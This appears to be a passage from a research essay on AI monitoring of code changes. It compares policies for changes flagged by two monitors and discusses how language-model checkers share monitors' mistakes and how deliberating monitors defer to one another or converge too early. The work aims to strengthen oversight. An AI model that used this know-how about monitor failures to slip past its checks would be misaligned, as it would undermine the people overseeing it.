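| Policy for 1,000 double flags | Blocked automatically | Good changes among them | Full reviews |
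|---|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 1,000 | 123 | 0 |
| Require a shared reason, with random false reasons | 451 | 12 | 549 |
| Require a shared reason, with a shared cue | 537 | 99 | 463 |
| Check each reason, in either case | 798 | 0 | 202 |

Checking each reason does best here because the calculation assumes perfect checks. If the checker wrongly confirmed one false reason in ten, the shop would automatically block about 22 good changes when false reasons are random. A language model used as the checker could also share the monitors' mistakes, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, where the same outdated comment misled the judge. Some reasons are also hard to check, since a program can test whether refunds have a limit but not whether a comment is degrading.

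The remaining option is to let the overseers see one another's reasons. Monitor C could read the other two notes, open the file and find both faults, and A and B could each confirm the fault they had missed. All three would then agree on the verdict and the reasons. But C might also accept the notes without opening the file, which would produce the same agreement without any new evidence.

List and Pettit discuss deliberation as a way to bring a group's views close enough together for majority voting to work, but cite Sunstein's work on group polarisation as a reason to doubt that deliberation will do this. Research on language models raises similar doubts. Wawer and Chudziak report in their review that debate between agents with the same training data tends towards their shared misconceptions, and that groups of models have settled on an answer too early, within two rounds. Debates between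 different models can also worsen results when agents defer to one another, and longer exchanges increase the problem.

A developer can limit this risk by collecting every verdict and reason before the monitors exchange anything. During the exchange, the developer should ask each monitor to confirm or refute particular claims by pointing to lines of code, not to vote again. If C changes its answer after finding the line that logs card numbers, an engineer can check that line. The developer should count C's original vote if C changes its answer without citing anything new.
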